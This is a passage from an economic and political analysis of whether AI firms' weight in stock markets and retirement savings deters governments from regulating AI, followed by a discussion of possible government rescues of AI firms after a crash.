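Most proposed AI laws are much milder than a global pause and would require companies to test models, publish safety plans and report accidents. If complying costs a lab $200 million a year and investors value it at 25 times its profits, the law would reduce its value by $5 billion, or a third of one per cent of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. A lab's shares often move more than that in an hour, so no event study of a single company could detect the effect.

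Rules that delay a product cost more. If a company's revenue grows at a yearly rate g, and a rule puts all its future revenue back by d years, each year's revenue is lower by

1 − (1 + g)^(−d)

For a three-month delay, the formula gives a loss of 1.4% when growth is 6% a year, 8% when it is 40%, and 16% when revenue doubles every year. These are upper limits for most firms, because older models keep earning during the delay, and a lab loses fewer customers if its rivals also have to wait. The formula also helps explain why a three-month review that would hardly matter to a drug company alarms a frontier lab. A rule causes no delay (d = 0) if it requires testing the lab already does before release and lets it release on the planned date.

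## Does fear of a market fall keep governments from regulating AI?

Testing and disclosure rules would take little off AI firms' value, but a global pause might take more than a quarter off the S&P 500. Some writers argue that the prospect of such losses already restrains governments, whatever the merits of a particular rule. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulation lowers the share prices of AI-linked firms.
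2. The loss reaches voters through their savings, and the wider economy through spending and investment.
3. Officials expect voters to blame them for the loss.
4. Officials therefore drop the regulation or weaken it.

Governments also hold back from regulating AI for other reasons, so light regulation does not confirm that fear of a market fall is stopping them. Confirming it would require evidence that officials would have acted differently if AI firms had made up a tenth of the market instead of half.

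### Lee's version and Hall's

Lee focuses on workers whose pension contributions flow automatically into AI firms, and calls them a "structural constituency" for those firms. A farm lobby has to recruit and organise members, but workers with 401(k) accounts share an interest in high AI share prices without meeting or even knowing it. Her examples of policies that would hurt them are breaking up Alphabet, restricting the data that companies use to train language models, and imposing costs on firms that replace workers with AI. Savers would see the loss at once on their account statements, while benefits such as more privacy or less monopoly power would come slowly and be hard to notice. She concludes that AI firms have this protection even without lobbying.

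Lee also thinks that weak wages make the problem worse. In the last quarter of 2025, labour received 54.4% of the income of US businesses outside farming. That share has fallen gradually for decades, so workers rely more on investment returns. Office staff whose jobs AI threatens therefore profit from their own replacement through their savings. But their gains on shares rarely match their losses in wages. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in a typical default fund owns about $26,000 of AI shares. If those shares rose by half, she would gain $13,000, while six months out of work would cost her $30,000.

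Hall argues that the Trump administration reverses a policy when markets fall far enough, and that a serious slowdown in AI would cause such a fall because the American economy now depends on AI investment. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest AI and technology companies produced 53% of the S&P 500's gains in 2025. In June 2026 he predicted that Democrats, if they won Congress, might also become less enthusiastic about regulation, for fear of seeming responsible for a crash. But he leaves open the possibility that investors will tolerate careful rules that reduce cybersecurity risks.

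Lee's version of the argument fails if savers pay no attention to their accounts. Hall's could still hold, because a president who treats the stock market as a measure of his own success may react to a fall even if few voters own shares.

### What a rule would cost a saver

Lee imagines a senator who has to explain to constituents why their retirement accounts dropped by 15%. AI shares alone would have to fall very far to cause that drop. A worker in her thirties with 54% of her account in an S&P 500 fund has about 26% of it in American AI firms, so those firms would have to lose 57% of their value. A colleague near retirement, with 30% in the same fund, has less than 15% in those firms, so their losses alone could not cut his account by 15% even if they became worthless.

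A rule that lowered AI share prices by 5% would cost the younger worker 1.3% of her account, or $1,300 on a balance of $100,000. Accounts like hers move by that much in many ordinary weeks, so she could not tell the rule's effect from other market movements. After the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November 2026, which would have cost her about $2,400, assuming only her US shares fell. By the following Monday, the market had recovered most of that week's losses.

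The richest tenth of households also own most of the dollars at stake. This weakens Lee's picture of a mass constituency, but the political pressure could still be strong, because wealthy Americans vote at higher rates than poor ones and give most of the money in election campaigns. A loss concentrated among them might worry a senator more than the same loss spread evenly.

### Does owning shares change political views?

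People who own shares differ from people who don't in age, income and much else, so comparing the two groups' opinions cannot show how owning shares affects people's views. Two randomised experiments avoid this problem.

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into investors and a control group about six weeks before the March 2015 election. The investors received about $50 or $100 in assets that tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, or in vouchers to buy shares, and could trade part of their holdings each week. All participants answered political questions in separate surveys that they did not connect with the investing, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

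In the control group, 36% voted for parties sceptical of peace talks with the Palestinians. The investors were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to do so, and 4 to 6 points more likely to vote for parties that supported talks. The experiment also affected voting intentions a year later.

To test whether people voted to protect their own money, Jha and Shayo also had some investors, chosen at random, cash out before election day. If self-interest explained the result, it should have disappeared among these investors, but it was at least as strong. The researchers concluded that following the market had made participants think more about what conflict costs the whole economy. This challenges Lee's argument, which depends on savers' material interest, because people who never open a pension statement have that interest but don't follow the market through their savings.

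In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo studied economic views in England. Their experiment, which they describe on the economic research website VoxEU, included 2,700 adults, about 60% of whom had never invested in shares. They gave 1,560 of the participants £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded real shares, such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, for real money. Others traded with pretend money, or bought assets that followed the results of American baseball teams.

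Those who traded real shares moved right on questions of fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success, by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The researchers found no reliable effect for pretend money or baseball. The real-share group also moved right on market regulation and taxation, but not on unemployment benefits. Their support for letting people invest national insurance contributions, which fund the state pension, in shares rose by 7.5 percentage points from about 24%. The performance of their own investments made little difference.

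Margalit and Shayo's result on regulation is the best experimental support for Lee, but their participants made decisions every week, whereas Lee's savers make none. A closer parallel comes from Finland, where customer-owned telephone companies were converted into listed companies and their customers became shareholders. Markku Kaustia, one of the researchers, called these customers "involuntary" investors when he presented the work at the Tinbergen Institute (2009). The published study, *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, estimates that right-of-centre parties gained between 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas. Comparisons with conversions without a stock market listing suggest that the windfall alone does not explain the gain.

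Even these customers knew that they owned part of a particular company, whereas most holders of target-date funds don't know that they own part of Nvidia. None of the three studies covered AI. A shift to the right need not mean opposition to AI rules, since American voters of both parties oppose data centres. An investor who learned to think about risks to the whole economy might even worry more about AI accidents.

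*How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, an earlier draft by Margalit and Shayo (2017), cites Jason Barabas's finding that Americans' support for putting Social Security money into shares rose and fell with the stock market, and reacted more strongly to falls than to rises. A crash in AI shares might therefore turn savers against investing their pensions in the market, as well as against whichever politician had regulated AI.

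### Who gets the blame?

Share prices jumped on Wednesday 4 November 2026, after the Democrats' election victory, and President Trump claimed credit for the conditions behind the rise. When prices plunged on Thursday, he told voters "you only have yourselves to blame" (Berkowitz 2026, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*). Prices partly recovered on Friday after a strong jobs report (Barrett 2026, *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash*). Wednesday's rise makes it harder to blame the election for Thursday's fall.

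Republican commentators quickly made the attack that Lee predicts. Smith's *Democrats Haven't Taken Power Yet* (2026), a column on the conservative site RedState, said the Democrats' AI agenda was already "punishing your portfolio". The message also reached people who don't read partisan sites. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) pointed out that ordinary Americans own AI shares through 401(k)s and pensions.

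Democrats continued to pursue AI regulation after the fall. Two days later, *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the party's incoming members were preparing a series of AI rules. A month after the fall, following further losses at Nvidia, the party still argued that the speed of AI development demanded action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

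The people who made these statements do not yet have to pass any laws. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. A weak compromise next year would not prove that Democrats had given way out of fear of the market, because Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as split between compromise and sweeping regulation in June, five months before the market fell.

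The election result also suggests that voters do not reward high share prices much. The Nasdaq had reached a record four weeks earlier, and the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% over the summer, yet the president's party lost seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships. Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026) attributes the defeat largely to the war in Iran and the cost of fuel. But voters may punish a crash more than they reward a boom, and no published study appears to have measured whether they would blame a lawmaker for losses in their retirement accounts.

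### The tariff reversal of April 2025

The clearest recent case of a US government changing course during a market fall involved tariffs, not AI. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced very high tariffs on imports from most countries. By 8 April the S&P 500 was 19% below its February peak, according to PolitiFact, and on 9 April he paused most of the tariffs for 90 days. Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How fears of a bond market catastrophe convinced Trump to hit pause* that he could bear the political pain for one week.

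Trump said that people were "getting yippy" and acknowledged that markets, especially the bond market, had played a part in his decision to pause tariffs (WGBH, 2025). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, denied this and said the pause was part of the president's strategy. Bessent had an obvious reason to deny it, since admitting that markets had forced the change would have weakened the American position in trade talks.

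Most accounts give bonds a larger role than stocks. Jeremy Stein (2025), a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, wrote that there could be "little doubt" that worries about the bond market drove the pause. Tully (2025), in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'*, thought the fall in share prices had not especially bothered Trump. The yield on ten-year government bonds had risen from about 4% to about 4.5% in a few days. Higher yields raise mortgage rates and the government's borrowing costs, and a disorderly bond market can threaten the whole financial system.

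A president who tolerated a 19% fall in the S&P 500 until bonds came under strain might also tolerate an AI slump that left bonds stable. When AI shares fell in November 2026, government bonds did not sell off as they had in the earlier episode, which limits what that episode can show about AI. The danger to regulation would be greater if investors who lost faith in AI also marked down the bonds of indebted governments, as the Bank of England has warned they might.

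The tariffs were also easy to reverse, because the president had imposed them himself and could suspend them with a signature. Export controls on AI models are similarly easy to reverse. Undoing a statute on AI testing would take another vote of both houses, and the market might have recovered by then. Investors' fear is therefore likely to affect legislation mostly before it passes, when its effect is much harder to observe.

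### What officials say about state AI laws

Officials seldom admit to protecting share prices, but the Trump administration has been open about protecting AI investment. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026, said in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, Asianet Newsable reported. In May 2026, he wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He conceded that polls might show AI to be unpopular, but said that economic growth was not (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

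Sacks relied on an estimate that AI had supplied 75% of US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when investment in computers, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of 2% growth. Hall gives 93% for the same quarter, mainly because he uses a lower growth figure (1.49 points out of 1.6%). Both estimates exaggerate the economy's dependence on AI because they include research and software unrelated to AI and do not subtract imports, which supply much of the equipment. If half of the spending went on imports, the contribution would be about 0.75 points. But officials who believe such figures may act on them, and Sacks had already argued while in office, at a meeting with technology leaders and lawmakers, that slowing AI would damage growth.

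The administration's main decision on AI regulation in this period was a December 2025 order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge such laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with federal policy. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump says that AI investment is helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatens this "Growth 'Engine'". He also cites the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, "Woke AI", and the risk that China will catch up. Neither he nor the White House mentions share prices or pensions. These stated reasons support the growth part of Hall's argument, but not Lee's argument about savers.

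Congress's votes on state AI laws are evidence against the idea that fear of a market fall prevents regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the S&P 500 was at a record high. The bar had drawn criticism from both parties, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). That autumn, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Congress left it out again, according to Roll Call (2025), and Trump turned to an executive order. If senators were afraid of harming AI firms' value, blocking state laws would have been an easy way to protect it.

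### Lobbying and China as rival explanations

AI firms and their investors have spent heavily on politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Elon Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans in 2026. These sums count somewhat against Lee's claim that retirement savings protect the industry for free, since companies that felt safe would have less reason to spend so much. But firms also lobby over details, so the spending does not show that savers' stake in the industry gives it no protection.

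Some of the influence is more direct. On 29 September 2026 Trump brought AI leaders to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on Americans' fears about the technology. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, sat at the table with them. A government afraid of a market fall would probably choose a voluntary accord, but so would one that listens to the industry or dislikes regulation on principle.

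Rivalry with China could explain the same restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that 1,200 different state laws might make America lose the AI race. A government with this worry would resist AI rules even if no AI company had listed shares. It would also restrict chip exports to China at a cost to Nvidia's shareholders, as both the Biden and Trump administrations have done. Fear of a market fall would not explain those controls, though it might help explain why Trump later relaxed some of them.

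The explanations can reinforce each other. A lobbyist who warns a senator about China can also mention pensions, and the pension argument is harder to ignore when AI firms make up half of the index. Separating market fear from the other explanations would require a case in which officials abandoned a rule after share prices fell, while lobbying and the rivalry with China stayed the same. There is no clear case of this yet in AI policy.

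### Action in spite of the market

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, the kind of action that should be unlikely if Hall's argument is right. AI shares hardly reacted. Hall attributes this to investors expecting Trump to back down. The model later returned.

This explanation runs into a logical problem when investors anticipate the government's response. Suppose a restriction would cut share prices by 10% if it lasted, and the government will lift it only if prices fall by more than 5%. If investors expect the government to lift it, prices stay up, the government has no reason to act, and the investors are wrong. If they expect the restriction to last, prices fall by 10%, the government lifts it, and they are wrong again. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 2010, in cases such as a regulator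 monitoring a bank's share price. AI shares did not fall, so a fall cannot have caused Fable's return. The investors' calm makes sense only if they thought something other than prices would make Trump relent, such as complaints from customers or fear of lower growth.

Voters have been less cautious than Lee's argument would predict. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Many of these voters must have had AI shares in their retirement accounts.

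The local votes are a weak test, though. People in a town that blocks a data centre avoid its noise, water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, while the effect on Nvidia's share price is far too small to notice. The same people might vote differently on a national limit. The Texas governor's race came closer to a real test, because Texas is one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged to halt new data centre construction in the state, beat a three-term incumbent. But voters had many other reasons to choose her, including anger about the war and fuel prices.

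Polls also show support for regulation. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question mentioned slower development but not lost retirement savings. A poll that mentioned a likely loss, such as $1,300 on a $100,000 account, would test Lee's argument directly.

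### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan have both passed AI laws, even though one or two chip makers dominate their stock markets. If dependence on a few companies prevented regulation, both should regulate AI less than America does. South Korea's AI Basic Act, one of the first general national AI laws, took effect in January 2026, and Taiwan's legislature passed a framework law in December 2025. Both laws are mild. The largest fine in South Korea's is 30 million won, about $20,000, and Taiwan's sets out principles without penalties. Neither threatens Samsung, SK hynix or TSMC, which sell most of their AI chips to American companies. Concentration in chip makers therefore does not stop a country from regulating AI models, but these laws are little evidence of how governments would treat rules that hurt the dominant companies.

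A Korean tax dispute is better evidence for Lee's argument. At the end of July 2025 the government proposed taxing the gains of more shareholders by lowering the threshold from holdings of 5 billion won to 1 billion. The KOSPI index fell almost 4% the next day, and more than 100,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The government dropped it in September, although it would have applied only to investors with at least 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) in a single company.

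The reversal followed a fall in the market, and small investors demanded it even though few of them would have paid the tax. But Korea's small investors mostly choose their own shares, follow prices closely and organise online, which makes them more like the participants in the English experiment than Americans in default funds. The policy was also a tax on shareholders, so its link to their investments was hard to miss.

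Taiwan is a counterexample. Its government requires TSMC to keep its most advanced production technology at home, which limits what the company can build abroad, even though Taiwan's main stock index depends heavily on TSMC. The government put national security ahead of the company's freedom, much as the US did when it restricted Nvidia's exports.

### A reason to want stricter control

Exposure to AI shares can also push governments towards regulation. Finance ministries and central banks have to deal with a crash whatever causes it, and a serious AI accident could cause one. An emergency ban after such an accident could do far more damage than rules that companies had years to prepare for.

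If testing rules cut the value of AI firms by 1%, the S&P 500 would fall by about 0.5%. If an accident led to a two-year global pause, the index would fall by 27.8%, by McCluskey's estimate. On these figures, the rules would be worth their cost to shareholders if they reduced the chance of such an accident by at least 1.8 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 27.8), even without counting the harm from the accident itself. A larger AI share of the market would raise the cost of both a pause and the rules, so growing dependence does not by itself strengthen the case for or against the rules.

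The Bank of England and the ECB have both warned about AI share prices and debt. So far they have mainly been concerned with lending, opaque commitments and indebted funds. They can demand better information from lenders and tell governments what a disorderly fall would cost, but they have no power to decide when a lab may release a model. Elected officials face a different incentive, because a rule imposes costs while they are in office, and the accident it prevents might have happened under a successor.

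### Changing how Americans save

Lee thinks regulators will not be free to act until workers' retirement depends less on a few companies. She suggests redesigning indexes, giving workers practical ways to leave default funds, making funds disclose concentration in plain language, and expanding Social Security, the US public pension. The table applies the first three to $100 in US shares and the last to new retirement saving.

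| Reform | Effect on AI exposure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight index as the default | From about $49 to $8 | Higher fees and trading costs; smaller gains when large firms do well |
| More choice of funds | Little change unless workers use it | Administration; poor choices by some savers |
| Plain disclosure of concentration | None directly | Very small |
| Larger public pension | New saving no longer depends on share prices | Higher taxes or public borrowing |

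An equal-weight index gives each of the 500 companies 0.2%, so Bianco's 41 AI-linked firms would make up 8.2% of it instead of 48.7%. One large equal-weight fund charges 0.20% a year, or $200 on $100,000, while the cheapest ordinary S&P 500 funds charge about 0.03%, or $30. Missing the growth of the largest companies has cost investors far more than the higher fee. Before fees, $100 invested in the ordinary index at the start of 2023 grew to $158 in two years, compared with $129 in the equal-weight version. If AI shares fell sharply, the equal-weight version could do better.

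Savers can reduce their exposure this way, but someone still has to own the AI firms. Index funds hold about a quarter of the S&P 500, so if half of that money moved to equal weights, the funds would have to sell roughly a tenth of all the shares in AI companies. A quick reform could set off the market fall it was meant to make harmless. A gradual one, applied only to new contributions, would avoid this but take decades to have much effect.

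A limit on any one sector sounds gentler, but its reach would depend on how index providers classify companies. They put Alphabet and Meta in communications and Amazon among consumer companies, so a limit on technology would miss three of the five hyperscalers. Covering all five would require an official list of AI companies, and firms would lobby over who was on it.

Changing the default fund would do more than adding choices, because most workers can already leave their default and few do. US pension law already requires employers to diversify a plan's investments to reduce the risk of large losses, and Lee wants regulators to consider whether extreme concentration in one sector meets that standard. Employers would be wary, because workers could sue over a default that was too concentrated or one that had lagged the market.

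Disclosure would cost the least of the reforms, but its political effects are the hardest to predict. A yearly statement that $26 of every $100 in an account depends on AI firms might persuade some savers to move their money, but it might also create the constituency that Lee fears. In the English experiment, people who traded real shares with real money at stake moved to the right on market regulation. Most savers already have money at stake, and they would learn from the statement how much of it is in AI.

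A larger public pension would separate retirement income from the stock market more completely, because Social Security pays benefits from payroll taxes and a trust fund that holds only government bonds. It pays out about $1.5 trillion a year, so raising benefits by a tenth would cost around $150 billion a year. Congress would have to find that money while the system is already short. Its trustees projected in 2025 that the retirement fund would run out in 2033, after which taxes would cover 77% of promised benefits. Existing 401(k) balances would also stay in the market for as long as their owners lived.

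None of these reforms would reduce the pressure that Hall describes. A president worried about growth, bond yields or the finances of wealthy donors would have the same worries even if every worker in America held an equal-weight fund. The reforms may still be worthwhile as protection for savers, but they look like a slow and expensive way to free regulators, given how little evidence there is so far that ordinary savers are the ones holding regulators back.

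## Would governments rescue AI firms after a crash?

A crash would force governments to decide within days who should bear the losses. Some firms are too big to fail, meaning their collapse would do so much damage that investors expect a government to rescue them. If AI firms are among them, taxpayers already bear part of their risk. A rescue would also give a government more power over AI firms than it normally has.

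### Too big to fail

In The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?*, the law professor Kevin Frazier retells the story of the Chicago bank Continental Illinois as a warning about AI labs. The bank had been cautious until the mid-1970s, when it began lending aggressively, and within a few years it was the largest commercial and industrial lender in the US. Many of the loans went bad, depositors fled in 1984, and regulators spent billions of dollars keeping the bank open.

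The 2008 rescues were far larger. On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, said he had never considered spending taxpayers' money to save it. But the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities for banks around the world. Congress then provided hundreds of billions of dollars for financial firms, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of mortgage securities.

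Rescues create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of defaulting in a year and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. The lenders need about 6 percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they expect a rescue half the time, they need only about 3. On $100 billion of debt, the company saves $3 billion a year and has a reason to borrow more, even though the government has spent nothing. This can happen even if rescues wipe out shareholders, as AIG's nearly did, because lenders set the interest rate.

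### How AI firms differ from banks

A bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If enough of them withdraw at once, even a sound bank can fail, because it cannot sell its loans quickly at a fair price. AI firms have no depositors. Their shareholders can get out only by selling to other investors, and most of their lenders have to wait until a loan falls due. A bankruptcy court can also keep a data centre running while it finds a buyer. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology companies, for which failure is normal.

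The contrast is weaker for a lab that spends more than it earns. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI forecast it would do so until 2030. If investors stopped providing new money, such a lab could run out of cash in months. Some private credit funds that lend to data centres let investors withdraw their money, so they can also face something like a run.

Size matters to the case for rescuing AI firms, as it does for banks, but in a different way. A resolution in the House of Representatives values ten or fewer giant AI-related firms at more than $27 trillion, over 80% of yearly US output. A fall in their shares would hurt savers, but it would not stop people's wages or card payments the way a collapse of the banks could.

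The links between firms are a closer match. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data centre that two smaller companies are building for Anthropic. The project has finance from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs and a guarantee from Google, which also invests in Anthropic. Trouble at Anthropic would affect all of these companies.

A business can usually switch from one AI lab's model to another's, but moving its whole computer system to a new cloud provider can take years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earn 63% of cloud revenue, so the failure of any of them would stop many unrelated businesses from operating, though the three are among the companies least likely to fail.

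The US military has several suppliers of AI models. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military depends much more on SpaceX, which won 28 of the 54 launches that the Space Force awarded in April 2025. SpaceX now owns xAI, so if the government had to rescue SpaceX to protect military launches, it might end up rescuing xAI too.

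### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could "backstop" loans for AI infrastructure. According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee would lower the interest rate and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will cover.

The second effect is more powerful. Suppose a lab has $4 billion of its own. It can buy $10 billion of chips if lenders cover 60% of the price, and $40 billion if they cover 90%. If the chips then lost half their value and the lab failed, lenders would be short by $1 billion in the first case and $16 billion in the second. If the government had fully guaranteed the loans, it would owe lenders the $16 billion.

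Friar retracted the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier labs, and if one failed, others would take its place (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). His argument covers the failure of one lab but not a slump in demand that hurts all of them.

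OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the government in writing to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres. OpenAI kept asking for the credit, which costs the public money whether or not the company fails, while a guarantee costs money only if it does.

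Officials told Bloomberg that week that they were not considering a backstop. Others thought the industry might need one. J.P. Morgan's analysts had estimated how much AI investment each kind of private finance could fund over five years and labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

### Promises not to rescue

Some Democrats in Congress have since come out against a bailout. In late October 2026, Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, submitted a House resolution with Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats opposing emergency loans, capital or guarantees for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms exposed to them (Casar, 2026). Instead, the firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would give back their gains, including any "survival bunkers". *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026)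 notes that Waters is expected to chair the committee that oversees financial firms when Democrats take over the House in January.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). On the right, *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to take the same position.

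These resolutions would not bind anyone, and lenders have good reason to doubt them. A government benefits from promising never to rescue a firm because the promise discourages reckless lending. But once the firm is about to fail, that lending has already happened, and keeping the promise only adds to the damage. Paulson, for example, abandoned his refusal to rescue failing firms after a day.

### Help that AI firms already receive

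Governments already support AI firms in ways that few people would call a rescue:

- The federal government backed a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*.
- About forty states subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales tax.
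- In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, also count looser rules as a form of rescue. They borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help that props up a distressed business without paying it directly. Their examples include a securities regulator's exemption for some data-centre debt, a White House proposal to limit liability for cyber incidents, and a bill to ease construction permitting, which the Senate passed in November 2026.

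The exemption could matter in a crash, since it makes risky debt easier to sell to more investors. But "bailout" is too strong a word for an industry whose newest listed company had just raised more than $81 billion from the public. The liability proposal is harder to reconcile with the administration's own statements, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

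### Supporting the whole market

A central bank can help AI firms without rescuing any of them. In February and March 2020 the S&P 500 lost 34% in under five weeks. As prices fell, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, and on 23 March it announced that it would buy companies' bonds. Share prices began to recover the next day and, with help from Congress's relief spending, the index was back at its record by August. The Fed bought only about $14 billion of corporate debt, because the announcement persuaded other investors to lend.

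After an AI crash, this kind of support is more likely than a rescue of one lab. Since 2010, US law has allowed the Fed to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, and never to insolvent ones, so it could not repeat the AIG loan. But it could cut interest rates without a vote in Congress. Casar's resolution would not rule out such support, since it is about rescuing insolvent firms.

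Shareholders would benefit a great deal from lower interest rates. By the share-price formula above, if lower rates cut the yearly return investors demand from 10% to 9%, a share whose payments grow at 6% a year gains a third in value. Most of the gain would go to the richest tenth of households. If the Fed bought a cross-section of new corporate bonds, it would also be buying AI debt, because hyperscalers now issue so many of them.

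Inflation was low in 2020, and higher inflation could make the Fed more reluctant to cut rates this time. Supporting the whole market also gives a government no bargaining power over individual companies, because none of them has to ask for help.

### The terms of a rescue

A government can demand a lot from a firm that does have to ask for a rescue. The US government took a stake of almost 80% in AIG in 2008. In March 2009 it forced out the head of General Motors, which was relying on federal loans, and it later took a stake of about 60% in the company. That May the car industry accepted national fuel-economy rules and agreed to drop lawsuits against state limits on emissions. Ford accepted the deal too, although it had not taken a rescue loan, so the loans do not fully explain why the industry agreed.

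Ramzanali wants Congress to set the terms of any rescue before a crash. He argues that Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act in a hurry after the 2008 crisis, and the largest banks are now bigger than they were then. He also cites the 2023 rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, a mid-sized lender, as evidence that the law failed, although the rescue protected depositors and not shareholders.

He first recommends against bailing out AI firms, related technology companies or the financial firms exposed to them. If Congress gives aid anyway, he thinks the public should get something of comparable value, such as shares. He would also have public bodies buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud for researchers, perhaps run by the national laboratories.

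The most radical proposal is a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It would bar companies that make AI models or applications from owning data centres, chip businesses or power plants, but they could still rent computing. Ramzanali works out what this would mean for the main firms.

| Company | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
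| Alphabet | Sell Google Cloud and its chip, energy and data-centre businesses |
| Amazon | Separate its cloud business from its shop, and give up the cloud business's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Separate Azure, with its data centres and chips |
| Nvidia | Sell its stakes in dozens of AI companies |
| OpenAI | Leave its data-centre ventures and sell its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave |
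| SpaceX | Undo its merger with xAI, or drop its planned data centres in space |

A new agency would then regulate digital markets for privacy, competition and transparency. Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers would have to serve customers without discrimination, much as utilities do.

The separation would stop suppliers from inflating demand by investing in their own customers, but it would not remove the largest links between the firms, which are contracts. Oracle's reported $300 billion deal with OpenAI would be just as risky for Oracle if neither company owned a stake in the other. The banking precedent is also doubtful. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank with little ordinary banking business, so separating investment banking from ordinary banking would not have saved it.

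Data centres for the public cloud would be cheap after a crash because few people would want to use them, but they would still be expensive to run. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at full power uses about $530 million of electricity a year.

### The government as shareholder

Public ownership of AI shares has support well beyond Ramzanali. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders made a similar case (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at its listing price. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing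 a stake.

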